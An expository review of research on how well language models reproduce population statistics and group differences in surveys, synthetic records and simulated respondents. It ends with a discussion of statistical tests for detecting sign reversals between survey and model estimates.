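The zero point also depends on the outcome. Forecasting "no" for everyone gives an average error equal to the share of people for whom the true answer is "yes", which is 20 points for the illness in the table. For health insurance, it is only about 8 points, because about 8% of Americans are uninsured. A model that is off by 9 points on average would therefore score nothing on insurance but 55 on the illness.

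### The scores

The open models in the main comparison had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4. When the researchers used the answer letters, the best average score was 22 for tasks with one variable and 17 for tasks with several. When they asked for a probability instead, the best averages were 41 and 33. For an outcome that 20% of people have, a score of 33 would usually mean an average error of about 13 percentage points.

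Models did best on arrests, occupations, degrees and the census questions. The agencies behind three of these four sources publish the exact figures on their websites, so the tables may have been in the models' training data. Scores did not clearly fall as the number of variables rose from two to five. This is weak evidence against the pessimistic theory, because only three tasks have five variables.

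The researchers also tested two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. o4-mini works through a problem in writing before it answers. To limit the cost, they used 63 of the 94 larger tasks, all with two or three variables, and asked only for probabilities. Both models did better than the open ones, but neither reached the mean baseline, which scores 46 on these tasks.

Plečko and colleagues point out that if zero were set at the mean baseline, every model they tested would score close to zero. They conclude that current language models do not know real-world distributions, however they are asked. In their example, a woman wants to know her chance of having diabetes. On average over these tasks, someone who looked up the national rate and ignored age, sex and income would have had a more accurate figure than someone who asked GPT-4.1.

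### Do the models lack the knowledge?

The conclusion is stronger than the scores support. Model B in the table would also score below the mean baseline, although it encodes the difference between the groups perfectly. An average score below 46 shows that the figures are inaccurate, but they may still carry information about groups. In the income test by Cruz and colleagues, a base model's probabilities were far too close to 50% but still ranked people well.

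Scores also depend on how the model is asked. In the May 2025 version of the study, Phi-4's average on the 94 larger tasks rose from 17 with answer letters to 33 with stated probabilities. Gemma 3 27B went from 13 to 33, and Llama 3 70B from 7 to 27. The weights were the same under both methods, so the letters must have understated what these models could supply. Llama 3 8B, however, did worse when asked for a probability. A low score therefore reflects the method as well as the model, and a third method might raise it again.

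Small changes to a benchmark can also affect scores. The best average on the one-variable tasks was 28 in the May 2025 version and 22 in the later one. Differences of a few points between models therefore deserve little weight, though the six-point drop doesn't change the overall conclusion.

Developers' efforts to make models cautious about race and sex could have lowered the scores even if the models had learned the statistics. The researchers checked this by splitting the 169 tasks into the 118 that mention race or sex and the 51 that don't. Most models did slightly better on the 51, but scores were poor in both sets, so caution about race and sex explains little of the shortfall.

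Two attempts to supply the missing information also failed. In one, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 access to web search on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all 11 again. However, improvement would have been hard to detect on most of these tasks. Eight concern marijuana use, and because roughly half of Americans have tried marijuana, the uniform guess is hard to beat. Two concern health insurance and leave a margin of only about 8 points. Scores also stop at zero, so a model could have cut its error from 30 points to 15 and still scored 0. In addition, a search engine is most useful for finding published tables, and few of those cross education with sex and race. A person who needed that figure would download the survey file and calculate it rather than search for it.

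The researchers also tried further training, using 2,500 short stories that Gemma 3 27B wrote about people drawn from the national drug-use survey. Each story mentioned the person's age, sex, race, education and use of five substances. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories. If the models had learned population statistics from these descriptions of individuals, they should have improved on the drug-use tasks, but they showed no consistent gain. When asked for probabilities, neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks with several variables. The experiment is small, and 2,500 stories contain few users of a drug as rare as heroin. Still, it suggests that, at least at this scale, training a small model on stories about individuals in the right proportions is not enough for it to state those proportions.

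There is good evidence for a narrower finding. Under both methods, models available in spring 2025 gave group figures that were less accurate on average than the overall rate would have been. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher than the open models, which gives some reason to expect higher scores from later systems, since OpenAI released both in April 2025 and the open models are mostly older and much smaller. The results don't show how much higher those scores would be.

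### Opinion shares stated outright

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compares distributions of political opinion stated by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with those in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which has about 60,000 American respondents. The comparison covers 84 policy questions and 20 groups, formed from five levels of ideology, two genders and two racial categories (white and non-white), for a total of 1,680 combinations of a question and a group.

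For each combination, the researchers asked the model to state the distribution of answers in the group. They also had it answer as a member of the group 20 times, with a justification each time, and counted the answers. They compared the results with the survey using the earth mover's distance, which resembles TV but also depends on how far the misplaced probability has to move along the answer scale. Putting people under "somewhat support" when they belong under "strongly support" adds less to the distance than putting them under "strongly oppose".

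The stated distributions were closer to the survey than the simulated individuals were in 1,299 of the 1,680 combinations (77.3%). The normalised distance from the survey averaged 0.090 for the stated distributions and about 0.197 for the simulated individuals. Simulation was usually worse because its 20 answers were often identical, and more draws would not have fixed this. The stated distributions had only slightly too much spread. Simulation was closer in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous, because identical answers are then almost right.

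Simulated individuals are a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show how accurate the stated distributions are relative to a mean baseline, which here would give every group the national distribution of answers. The mean baseline would probably do worse on these questions than on the benchmark's health questions, because very liberal and very conservative Americans disagree so sharply about policy. The result therefore supports asking for a distribution instead of simulating people, at least with this model, but it is weaker evidence on whether the figures are good enough to use.

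The error was about 0.016 higher for very conservative groups than for moderates, and 0.015 higher for conservative groups, with the question held constant. These differences are roughly a sixth of the average error of 0.090. Liberal groups had about the same error as moderates. Overall error did not differ significantly between men and women or between white and non-white groups. Pew's digital twins were similarly less accurate for Republicans, but they were also less accurate for Black adults. A single non-white category could easily hide such a problem because it averages errors across several groups.

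Gong and colleagues then tried to predict the errors from the group, the form of the prompt and a numerical representation of the question's text. They fitted a regression and tested it on questions left out of the fitting. It explained 53% of the variation in the stated distributions' error. For simulated individuals, the same approach predicted errors less accurately than assuming the average error. A pollster could use such a regression to decide which questions still need human respondents, but fitting it would first require survey data like the data used here. The survey came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, so the training data might have included the results.

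### Generated health records for two states

Some users need whole records of imaginary people rather than shares. Epidemiologists, for example, simulate the spread of disease with synthetic populations, in which each person's age, income and health must fit together. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, which is also in the benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write such records.

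The researchers asked the models for records representing the 2023 adult populations of Colorado and Mississippi, which differ considerably in income and health. Each record had answers to 14 questions from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large telephone health survey that the benchmark also uses. The researchers named the survey in the prompt and told the models to make the distributions as realistic as they could, but gave them no figures. The models wrote 75 records at a time until there were as many records as the survey had respondents, 6,220 in Colorado and 3,044 in Mississippi.

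The researchers compared each answer's distribution with the survey's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Even sizeable differences can give small values. On a yes-or-no question, the divergence between 50% and 60% is about 0.007, and between 50% and 75% it is about 0.05.

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.022 for Colorado and 0.046 for Mississippi, and Gemini averaged 0.026 and 0.031. Scores varied widely between variables. Across the four sets of records, sex matched almost perfectly, and flu vaccination, exercise and age all scored 0.010 or below. Smoking, income, heart disease and diabetes scored between 0.043 and 0.054. Health insurance was by far the worst at 0.129, comparable to mistaking 50% for 88% on a yes-or-no question. Gemini's records had too many people with insurance through an employer, while GPT-4.1's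 had too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. GPT-4.1's records included no uninsured people in either state.

Both models correctly described Colorado as healthier than Mississippi, so they were not just describing a typical American for both states. They slightly exaggerated how healthy Colorado is. But these comparisons test figures for a whole state, such as the share of Mississippians with diabetes, rather than figures for its poor or elderly residents, so they are easier than the benchmark's larger tasks.

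The researchers next used the records to build a population for every census tract, a neighbourhood-sized area. They reweighted the records until the mix of age, sex, race, income and education matched the official totals for the tract. This procedure, called iterative proportional fitting, can correct a shortage of elderly people by giving their records more weight, but it can't create a kind of person who appears in none of the records. The GPT-4.1 populations therefore still had no uninsured people.

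The reweighting reduced some divergences and increased others. The average divergence for GPT-4.1 in Mississippi fell from 0.046 to 0.021, with large improvements for income and smoking, but the divergence for body mass index rose from 0.008 to 0.048. Populations built in the same way from real survey records had an average divergence of 0.007 in both states. That comparison favours the real records, because the researchers checked them against the survey they came from.

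Outside estimates for each tract gave a more independent check. For the share of people in fair or poor health, the populations built from generated records correlated at 0.74 to 0.87 with estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared with 0.83 in both states for those built from real records. The shares themselves were less accurate, and in Colorado both models' populations had too few people in poor health. For insurance, the correlations with census estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.26 for generated records, compared with 0.59 and 0.48 for real ones.

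The official totals already supplied each tract's demographic mix, so the records mainly contributed the link between demographics and health. A high correlation across tracts suggests that both models associated poor health with roughly the right kinds of people, even where they got the number of such people wrong.

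## Do the implied relationships have the right direction and strength?

A model's association can match the population's, exaggerate it, miss it or reverse it. In the invented volunteering survey, graduates were 20 percentage points more likely to volunteer than people with only a school education. If a model also gives a difference of about 20 points, the association has the right direction and size. At 40 points it is exaggerated, at zero it is missing, and at minus 15 it is reversed. Many real results fall between these cases. A difference of 5 points, for example, has the right direction but is much too small. If the population has no difference, any clear difference in the model is spurious.

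Reversed associations are a more serious problem than exaggerated ones because they are harder to correct. A researcher who knows that a model doubles every difference can halve those differences. To correct reversals, the researcher must first find out which associations are reversed, and that usually requires the survey data the model was meant to replace.

### Reversals in a simulated election survey

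*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) made reversals prominent. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, to simulate 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, the election survey that Argyle and colleagues had also used. Each prompt gave the year and the respondent's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model rated 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Bisbee and colleagues collected 30 ratings of each group for each respondent, about 3.6 million in total.

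The overall synthetic averages all fell within one standard deviation of the real ones, which is a generous margin, and the groups came out in nearly the right order. The errors were larger within each party. Synthetic Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and the errors in such ratings were often 10 to 20 points. The synthetic answers also varied too little. A researcher who used them to plan a study of whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012 would conclude that 33 respondents were enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change, whereas the real data imply that about 300 are needed.

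To test the associations, Bisbee and colleagues put the real and synthetic ratings into the same regression, which in simplified form is

rating = a + b·x + S·(c + λ·x)

Here x is a characteristic such as income, and S is 0 for a real answer and 1 for a synthetic one. The coefficient of x is b in the real data and b + λ in the synthetic data, so λ is the difference between them. If b is 2 and λ is 3, the synthetic coefficient is 5, and the model exaggerates the association. If λ is −3 instead, the synthetic coefficient is −1, and the association is reversed. The actual regressions included all the characteristics at once. The researchers ran one for each of 11 groups in each of the two years, 22 in total.

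The real and synthetic coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases. The sign changed in 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all coefficients. About 33% of all coefficients differed significantly but kept the same sign, so errors in size alone were about twice as common as changes of sign.

The 15% for GPT-3.5 can include sign changes in relationships whose direction the survey did not establish. A significant λ shows that the survey and synthetic coefficients differ, but the survey coefficient may still be indistinguishable from zero. If the survey gives 0.3 with a margin of error of 1, and the synthetic data give −2, the sign has changed, but the survey estimate is compatible with a relationship in either direction. The share could be well below 15% under a definition like that of Wang and colleagues, which requires a clear difference in both the survey and the model.

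Accuracy also varied by characteristic. The coefficients for ideology were close to the real ones, and those for party had the right sign but tended to be too large. The coefficients for the other characteristics were much less accurate, and some had the wrong sign. Each regression held party and ideology constant, so the remaining associations with characteristics such as income or marital status were often small enough to change sign easily.

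The ANES should have been an easy test, because it is a well-known American survey and both waves came before the end of the model's training data. Bisbee and colleagues got worse results with other surveys. They also found that the same prompt gave less extreme ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model. The study is strong evidence that a researcher could not rely on GPT-3.5 for regression results, but because it tested a model from 2023, it is weak evidence of how often reversals occur in current ones.

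### Exaggerated or absent?

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, models greatly exaggerate the differences between groups, while in the other they barely reproduce the pattern of differences.

The evidence for exaggeration comes from *When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models against the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Its main measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups:

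η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

A value of 0 means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 means that their group determines the answer completely. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated Americans. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% in reality and up to 67% in the models.

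These results do not necessarily mean that the gaps between groups are too wide. The table shows invented results for two equal-sized groups answering on a numerical scale.

| | Gap between the groups' averages | Standard deviation within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Model D | 1.0 | 0.4 | 61% |
| Model E | 0.5 | 0.2 | 61% |
| Model F | −1.0 | 1.5 | 10% |

Model D has exactly the right gap, but its η² is six times too high because people in the same group give such similar answers. Model E has the same η² with only half the real gap. Model F has the right η², even though its association is reversed.

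*When Synthetic Users Fail* therefore also measured gaps directly, by comparing the groups with the highest and lowest shares of answers at the top end of each scale. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. On whether government should provide for everyone, the gap between education groups was less than 5 points in the international survey but 74 points in the model's answers. The model also had the wrong group highest in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

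The design probably explains some of this. The real figures come from the full surveys, but the model's come from about 100 simulated people per question, divided among the characteristic's groups. With groups this small, chance would widen the gap between the highest and lowest, and would sometimes put the wrong group on top, even if the model were perfect. Single answers can also widen the gap. If 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives the more common answer turns a gap of 10 points into one of 100. But chance can't plausibly account for a gap of 74 points between levels of education, and single answers aren't the whole explanation either. When Sonnet gave full distributions for the American questions, its median η² was still too high by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for single answers.

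The evidence for missing differences comes from *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, September 2026), which compared models with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. The study divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models included Gemma 4 31B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Using different questions, methods and versions produced 164 sets of results.

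The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real and simulated answers. The model's median score was 0.832, while the mean baseline scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 cases.

A second score, structure, measures whether the same groups resemble each other in the survey and in the model. It calculates the distance between every pair of groups' answers in each source, then the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The median was 0.060, where 1 would mean that the model ranked all the pairs in the same order as the survey. Thirty results were zero or below, but none was below −0.026, so da Silva and colleagues describe the real structure as absent rather than reversed.

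"Reversed" here does not refer to the direction of an association. A distance has no sign, so a model that made the happiest group the unhappiest, and vice versa, could still have a structure score of 1. The model in the volunteering table, whose association with education is backwards, would score 0.87. The low scores rule out a complete mirror image, which would have scored highly, but many differences could still be backwards while others are correct or missing. Sampling error in the survey also pulls the score towards zero, especially with groups this finely divided, so 0.060 probably somewhat understates how well the models do.

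Both studies can be right, partly because they covered different characteristics. The most extreme exaggeration in *When Synthetic Users Fail* involved political views, which da Silva and colleagues did not include in their profiles. Within-group variation also affects η² but not the distances between groups, so a model can exaggerate one while understating the other, as Model E does. Of 52 results for unmodified models in *Population Fidelity*, 43 showed smaller differences between groups than the survey did. The other nine showed larger differences, but only one of them had a structure score above 0.1, so a model can respond strongly to a demographic label without differentiating the right groups.

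Exaggerated and missing associations can also occur together. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, simulated respondents to two American surveys and one South Korean survey about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The prompts described each person's demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people they talked to. These facts explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's belief in the claims and willingness to share them, but 58% to 87% in the simulated answers. Part of the increase comes from averaging several models' answers before the analysis, which removes random variation, but averaging does not explain why the models relied almost entirely on attitudes and media habits. Removing social contacts from the predictors barely affected how well the simulated answers could be predicted, though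 it clearly worsened predictions of the real ones.

### The kernel of truth

Exaggeration in the right direction is what one theory of human stereotypes predicts. In 2016 the economist Pedro Bordalo and three colleagues formalised the idea that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth", meaning that people take a real difference between groups and overstate it. In their account, a trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

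representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so the ratio is at least 5. Red hair therefore comes to mind easily when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how common it is.

For a numerical trait, the theory gives the believed average of group A, when people compare it with group B, as

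believed average of A = (1 + γ) × true average of A − γ × true average of B

This is the true average of A plus γ times the true gap between A and B. Suppose Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3 on a seven-point policy scale, and γ is 0.5. People then believe Republicans are at 6 and Democrats at 2, so the believed gap is 4 when the true gap is 2. If γ is the same for both groups, the believed gap is (1 + 2γ) times the true gap. Beliefs are accurate when γ is 0. The believed gap disappears when γ is −0.5 and reverses only when γ is below −0.5.

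The theory requires γ to be positive, so it predicts that a model will exaggerate real differences but never reverse them. A model that reverses a real difference is evidence against the theory. So is a model that shows a difference where none exists, because γ times a gap of zero is zero.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues estimated γ for six models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (January 2025). They asked each model where the Republican and Democratic parties stood on ten ANES questions, then compared the answers with where the parties' supporters had placed themselves. The average γ was positive for every model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. GPT-4's average was 0.89, so it typically placed a party beyond its supporters' true average by 89% of the distance between the two groups' averages.

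The comparison is inexact because the models were describing parties, and politicians may hold more extreme positions than the people who vote for them. However, human respondents to the ANES answered the same question about the parties, and their γ was 0.44. Every model had a higher γ, so the models exaggerated more than people did.

Jeoung and colleagues repeated the test with a questionnaire that 919 people had answered about moral values such as loyalty and fairness. Five models again had a positive γ, though Llama 2 70B's was only 0.02. Llama 3 8B's was −0.33, which would shrink the gap between the parties to about a third of its true size if it applied to both parties. These figures are averages, and individual errors can be larger. Llama 3 8B's values had a standard deviation of 2.18, so the model probably exaggerated some differences and reversed others. The theory describes the typical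 result for these models well, but not every result.

### Differences with no human counterpart

The prediction that every believed difference between groups starts from a real one has held up less well. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) tested it with four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks, which have no agreed meaning. Three hundred people each looked at four of the pictures and wrote down the objects, concepts and feelings that came to mind. Other people predicted what members of two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or morning people and night people, would write. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.2 model did both tasks, answering the first as a member of each group.

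To measure how much the groups differed, the researchers had the same two models guess from the words alone which group a response belonged to. For people's own responses, the guesses were right 46% to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They were right 57% to 79% of the time for people's predictions about groups, and 71% to nearly 100% of the time for the models' predictions. For instance, when GPT-4o mini predicted what extroverts and introverts would write, both models could almost always tell the two apart.

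Zhao and colleagues call the models' behaviour "stereotype hallucination" because the models' predictions did not exaggerate either the real differences or those in the models' own responses. They describe people's predictions as ordinary exaggeration because they were closer to what people had written. Two features of the design make this contrast less certain. The instructions for the prediction task falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups, which encouraged both people and models to supply some. Also, a language model that sorts responses by stereotype will easily recognise stereotyped predictions but may miss real differences that don't fit the stereotypes, so the human groups may have differed more than its guesses suggest.

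Official statistics provide a firmer baseline. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) focuses on age because it can be checked objectively. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men across occupations. The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using typically male and female names. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men. When ChatGPT rated the résumés, it also gave older men higher scores than women.

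A difference of 1.6 years is small compared with a working life, but exaggeration of the workforce figures can't explain it, because those figures show no gap. The difference is in the same direction as the distortion in the online images. If text on the internet is similarly distorted, the model may have reproduced its training data accurately and still be wrong about the workforce.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) found some differences in models' answers that also appear in human answers and others that do not. It tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees on their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. Each model answered 68 questions in the role of various real respondents. The researchers then changed one fact in the profile and had the model answer again, so that any consistent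 change in the answers came from that fact.

Changing an employee from a non-manager to a manager, or the reverse, moved the scores by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees. The shift had the right direction in 99.6% of cases, where each case is one of 12 scores for one model. This is the closest match in direction and size in any of these studies, but the test was not hard. Managers reported clearly better results on most scores, so a model that simply treated managers as better employees would get nearly all the directions right.

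Changing the employee's gender moved the scores by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, and the direction agreed with the survey's about half the time, as it would by chance. The survey had found no significant gender difference on any score. Some models still shifted consistently in one direction, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accurately describe as an effect without support in the human data. But with 263 respondents, about a quarter of them men, the survey could reliably detect only differences several times larger than the models' average shift. The survey data on education were also limited. When the employee's education changed, models followed the direction of the survey's difference 99.8% of the time, but that difference rested on only 15 people with secondary education, and none of the comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

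### How often is the sign right?

Few studies report the simplest figure, how often a model gets the sign right. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, June 2025) reports it for correlations that GPT-4o stated directly. Gong and Castro Fernandez gave the model descriptions of two variables and their dataset, and asked for the correlation coefficient. They used the next-token probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write each possible number, smoothed these probabilities into a curve, and took the peak as the model's estimate.

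The test covered 2,096 pairs of variables from public datasets on many subjects, selected so that strong and weak correlations were about equally common. GPT-4o had the right sign for 78.8% of them, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. The average error was 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nearly all the signs were right when the true correlation was 0.7 or stronger in either direction. Accuracy fell sharply for correlations weaker than about 0.3 and was lowest near −0.15.

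Group differences in surveys often fall in this weak range. If 40% of one group and 20% of an equally large group volunteer, the correlation between group and volunteering is 0.22. A 20-point difference would matter a great deal to a charity, but GPT-4o was much less reliable in this test on correlations of that size. An ordinary set of survey questions would contain more weak correlations than this balanced selection, so the model would probably get the sign right less than 78.8% of the time.

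GPT-4o also tended to underestimate the strength of correlations, whereas simulated respondents usually exaggerate it. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the same model may produce cautious estimates when asked for numbers and stereotyped individuals when asked to simulate respondents.

GPT-4o's estimates depended on the context it was given, not only on remembered facts about the variables. Gong and Castro Fernandez took 84 pairs of variables for which GPT-4o had the right sign and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new context for each that would plausibly reverse the relationship. GPT-4o then gave the opposite sign for 95.2% of them. A wrong sign may therefore sometimes reflect a missing or misunderstood context, so it matters how the population is described.

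The most recent models with comparable figures are Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In November 2026, Imam gave them national results from recent European opinion surveys and had them estimate the answers of particular groups, such as an age band (*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, 2026). Because the prompt supplied the national figure, the models only had to estimate how each group differed from it. In a random selection of 400 group results, 382 differences were larger than expected from sampling error.

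The models scored between 79.3% and 82.9% for direction, depending on the model and the prompt. Imam counted an answer as half right if it gave the group exactly the national figure. This happened for 14% to 20% of the differences, partly because the models answered in whole percentages. Roughly 70% to 76% of the differences had the right direction and 10% to 11% were reversed, so answers that departed from the national figure had the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

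Imam founded the company that sells Simulayer, a rival product, so he had a commercial reason to make the Claude models look weak. But he does not claim a clear win. His model scored 84.3%, and its difference from the Claude models was within or at the edge of the margin of error. He has not released his model or named the surveys, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. A simple statistical method based on how each group had typically differed on earlier questions scored 76.8%, which suggests that much of the task is knowing how groups usually differ.

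Some of the apparent reversals may be due to sampling error in the surveys. The test for sampling error wrongly detects a difference in about one in twenty cases where the group does not really differ, and each of the 400 results had several answer options to test. The 382 differences therefore probably include some that arose by chance, and for those even a perfect model would have the "wrong" direction about half the time.

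## How can a sign reversal be tested?

An association is reversed when the true difference between two groups has opposite signs in the population and in the model. Researchers have only estimates of these differences, one from a survey and one from the model, and chance alone can give the two estimates opposite signs.

Two estimates can have opposite signs and differ significantly from each other without establishing a reversal. The GPT-3.5 election study counted its sign changes by these two criteria, so some of them may not be real reversals. The two invented cases in the table show why the criteria are too weak. Differences are in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large.

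| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Survey difference | +4 (1.5) | +1 (1.5) |
| Model difference | −6 (2.0) | −6 (2.0) |
| Gap between them | 10 (2.5) | 7 (2.5) |
| Gap divided by its standard error (z) | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 95% interval for the survey difference | +1.1 to +6.9 | −1.9 to +3.9 |
| 95% interval for the model difference | −9.9 to −2.1 | −9.9 to −2.1 |

The standard error of the gap is √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so both cases satisfy the shortcut. In Case A, both intervals exclude zero, so the evidence for a reversal is good. In Case B, the gap shows only that the model and the population differ. The true survey difference could be +2, in which case the model has the wrong sign; zero, in which case the model's association is spurious; or −1, in which case the model has the right sign but overestimates the size of the difference.

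The shortcut can often report a reversal when there is none. Suppose the true population difference is −0.75, half a standard error below zero, and the model's is −10. The model greatly exaggerates the difference but has the right sign. The survey estimate will still be positive whenever its chance error exceeds +0.75, which happens in 31% of samples, because 31% of a normal distribution lies more than half a standard deviation above its mean. The true gap between the model and the population is so large that nearly all of those samples also give a significant gap. The shortcut therefore reports a false reversal about 31% of the time, and this rate approaches 50% as the true population difference approaches zero.

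### Two one-sided tests

The claim in Case A has two parts: the population difference, δₛ, is positive, and the model's, δₘ, is negative. The null hypothesis, which the data must rule out, is that at least one part is false:

H₀: δₛ ≤ 0 or δₘ ≥ 0

H₁: δₛ > 0 and δₘ < 0

The right procedure is to test each part of the claim separately and conclude that there is a reversal only if both tests reject the null hypothesis. Each test is one-sided, so its p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far in the stated direction as the one observed if the true difference were zero. The p-value for the whole claim is the larger of the two. In Case A, the p-values are 0.004 for the survey and 0.001 for the model, so the overall p-value is 0.004. In Case B, they are 0.25 and 0.001, so the overall p-value is 0.25, and the data do not support a reversal.

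Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger 1980; journal article 1982) develops the general theory, using upholstery fabric as an example. A buyer wants fabric that meets standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, so they test each property at the 5% level and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. The chance of accepting fabric that fails a standard is then at most 5%, however many properties there are.

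If the population difference is really zero or negative, there is no reversal, and the procedure can wrongly report one only if the survey test rejects. That has a probability of at most 5%, and requiring the model's test to reject as well can only reduce it. The same argument works if the model's part of the claim is the false one. The argument doesn't require the two estimates to be independent, so it also holds when a simulation takes its profiles from the survey's own respondents.

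Because both tests must reject, neither needs a stricter significance level. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that the researcher has only one opportunity to wrongly reject the combined null hypothesis, and adds that a looser level for the separate tests may be justified when the procedure has little power. A looser level would be risky here, because Berger showed that the error rate reaches the full 5% when one property just fails its standard and all the others are excellent. In this setting, that means a population difference of zero and a very large difference in the model. Models that play respondents often exaggerate differences, so the model's test may reject almost automatically, leaving the survey test as the only protection against a false positive.

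Researchers often don't specify the direction of the reversal in advance, but they can still use the one-sided cutoff of 1.645 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. If the true population difference is zero, the survey estimate passes that cutoff in either direction 10% of the time, but only half of those results have the opposite sign to the model's estimate. If the estimates may be related, a cutoff of 1.96 for both keeps the error rate at or below 5%. Wang, Shan and Ku's definition of a reversal, two 95% intervals that exclude zero on opposite sides, uses the 1.96 cutoff.

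The test has low power, meaning that it misses many real reversals. If both true differences are twice their standard errors, it detects the reversal only 41% of the time. Berger (1988), in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means*, showed that when both differences are barely on the required side of zero, the test at the 5% level reports a reversal only about 0.25% of the time. He also constructed a test with the same maximum error rate that reports a reversal ten times as often in that case. But his test would report a reversal for z values of 0.05 and 0.10 and not for 0.05 and 1.6, where the evidence is stronger. Such a result would not be convincing, so a larger survey and more prompt wordings are better ways to gain power.

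### The same test in medicine

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a treatment may help some patients and harm others. They call this a qualitative interaction, and Gail and Simon published the standard test for it in 1985. According to *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996), the test divides each group's estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. It then adds up the squares for the groups with positive effects and, separately, for those with negative effects. The test detects a qualitative interaction only if both totals are large.

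If the survey and the model replace the two patient groups, this test becomes the one above. Each total contains one squared z, and the result depends on the smaller one, which is 7.1 in Case A and 0.44 in Case B. Held (2024), *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, is a function for the statistical language R. Its formula converts these values to p-values of 0.004 and 0.25, the same as before.

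The two methods differ when there are more than two sources. A researcher who enters a survey and five models into Gail and Simon's test might get a significant result because two of the models disagree with each other, even if the survey's sign is unclear. To show that a particular model reverses the survey's sign, the researcher has to test that model and the survey as a pair.

A non-significant result from the larger test is also only weak evidence against a reversal. Boos and colleagues considered a trial with ten equal groups and enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. In two of the groups, the effect was as large as the average but in the opposite direction. Gail and Simon's test had at most a 35% chance of detecting this reversal.

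### How often is a significant sign wrong?

Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison procedures*, gave the name "Type S error" (S for sign) to a confident claim that one quantity is larger than another when it is really smaller. They found that the rate of such errors can reach 50% with ordinary significance tests.

That figure is consistent with the 5% level of the test because the two are shares of different things. Suppose again that a true difference is half its standard error, this time above zero. The usual 95% interval is entirely above zero in 7.2% of samples and entirely below it in 0.7%. Confident claims in the wrong direction therefore occur in 0.7% of samples but make up about 9% of all confident claims. That second share approaches 50% as the true difference shrinks towards zero.

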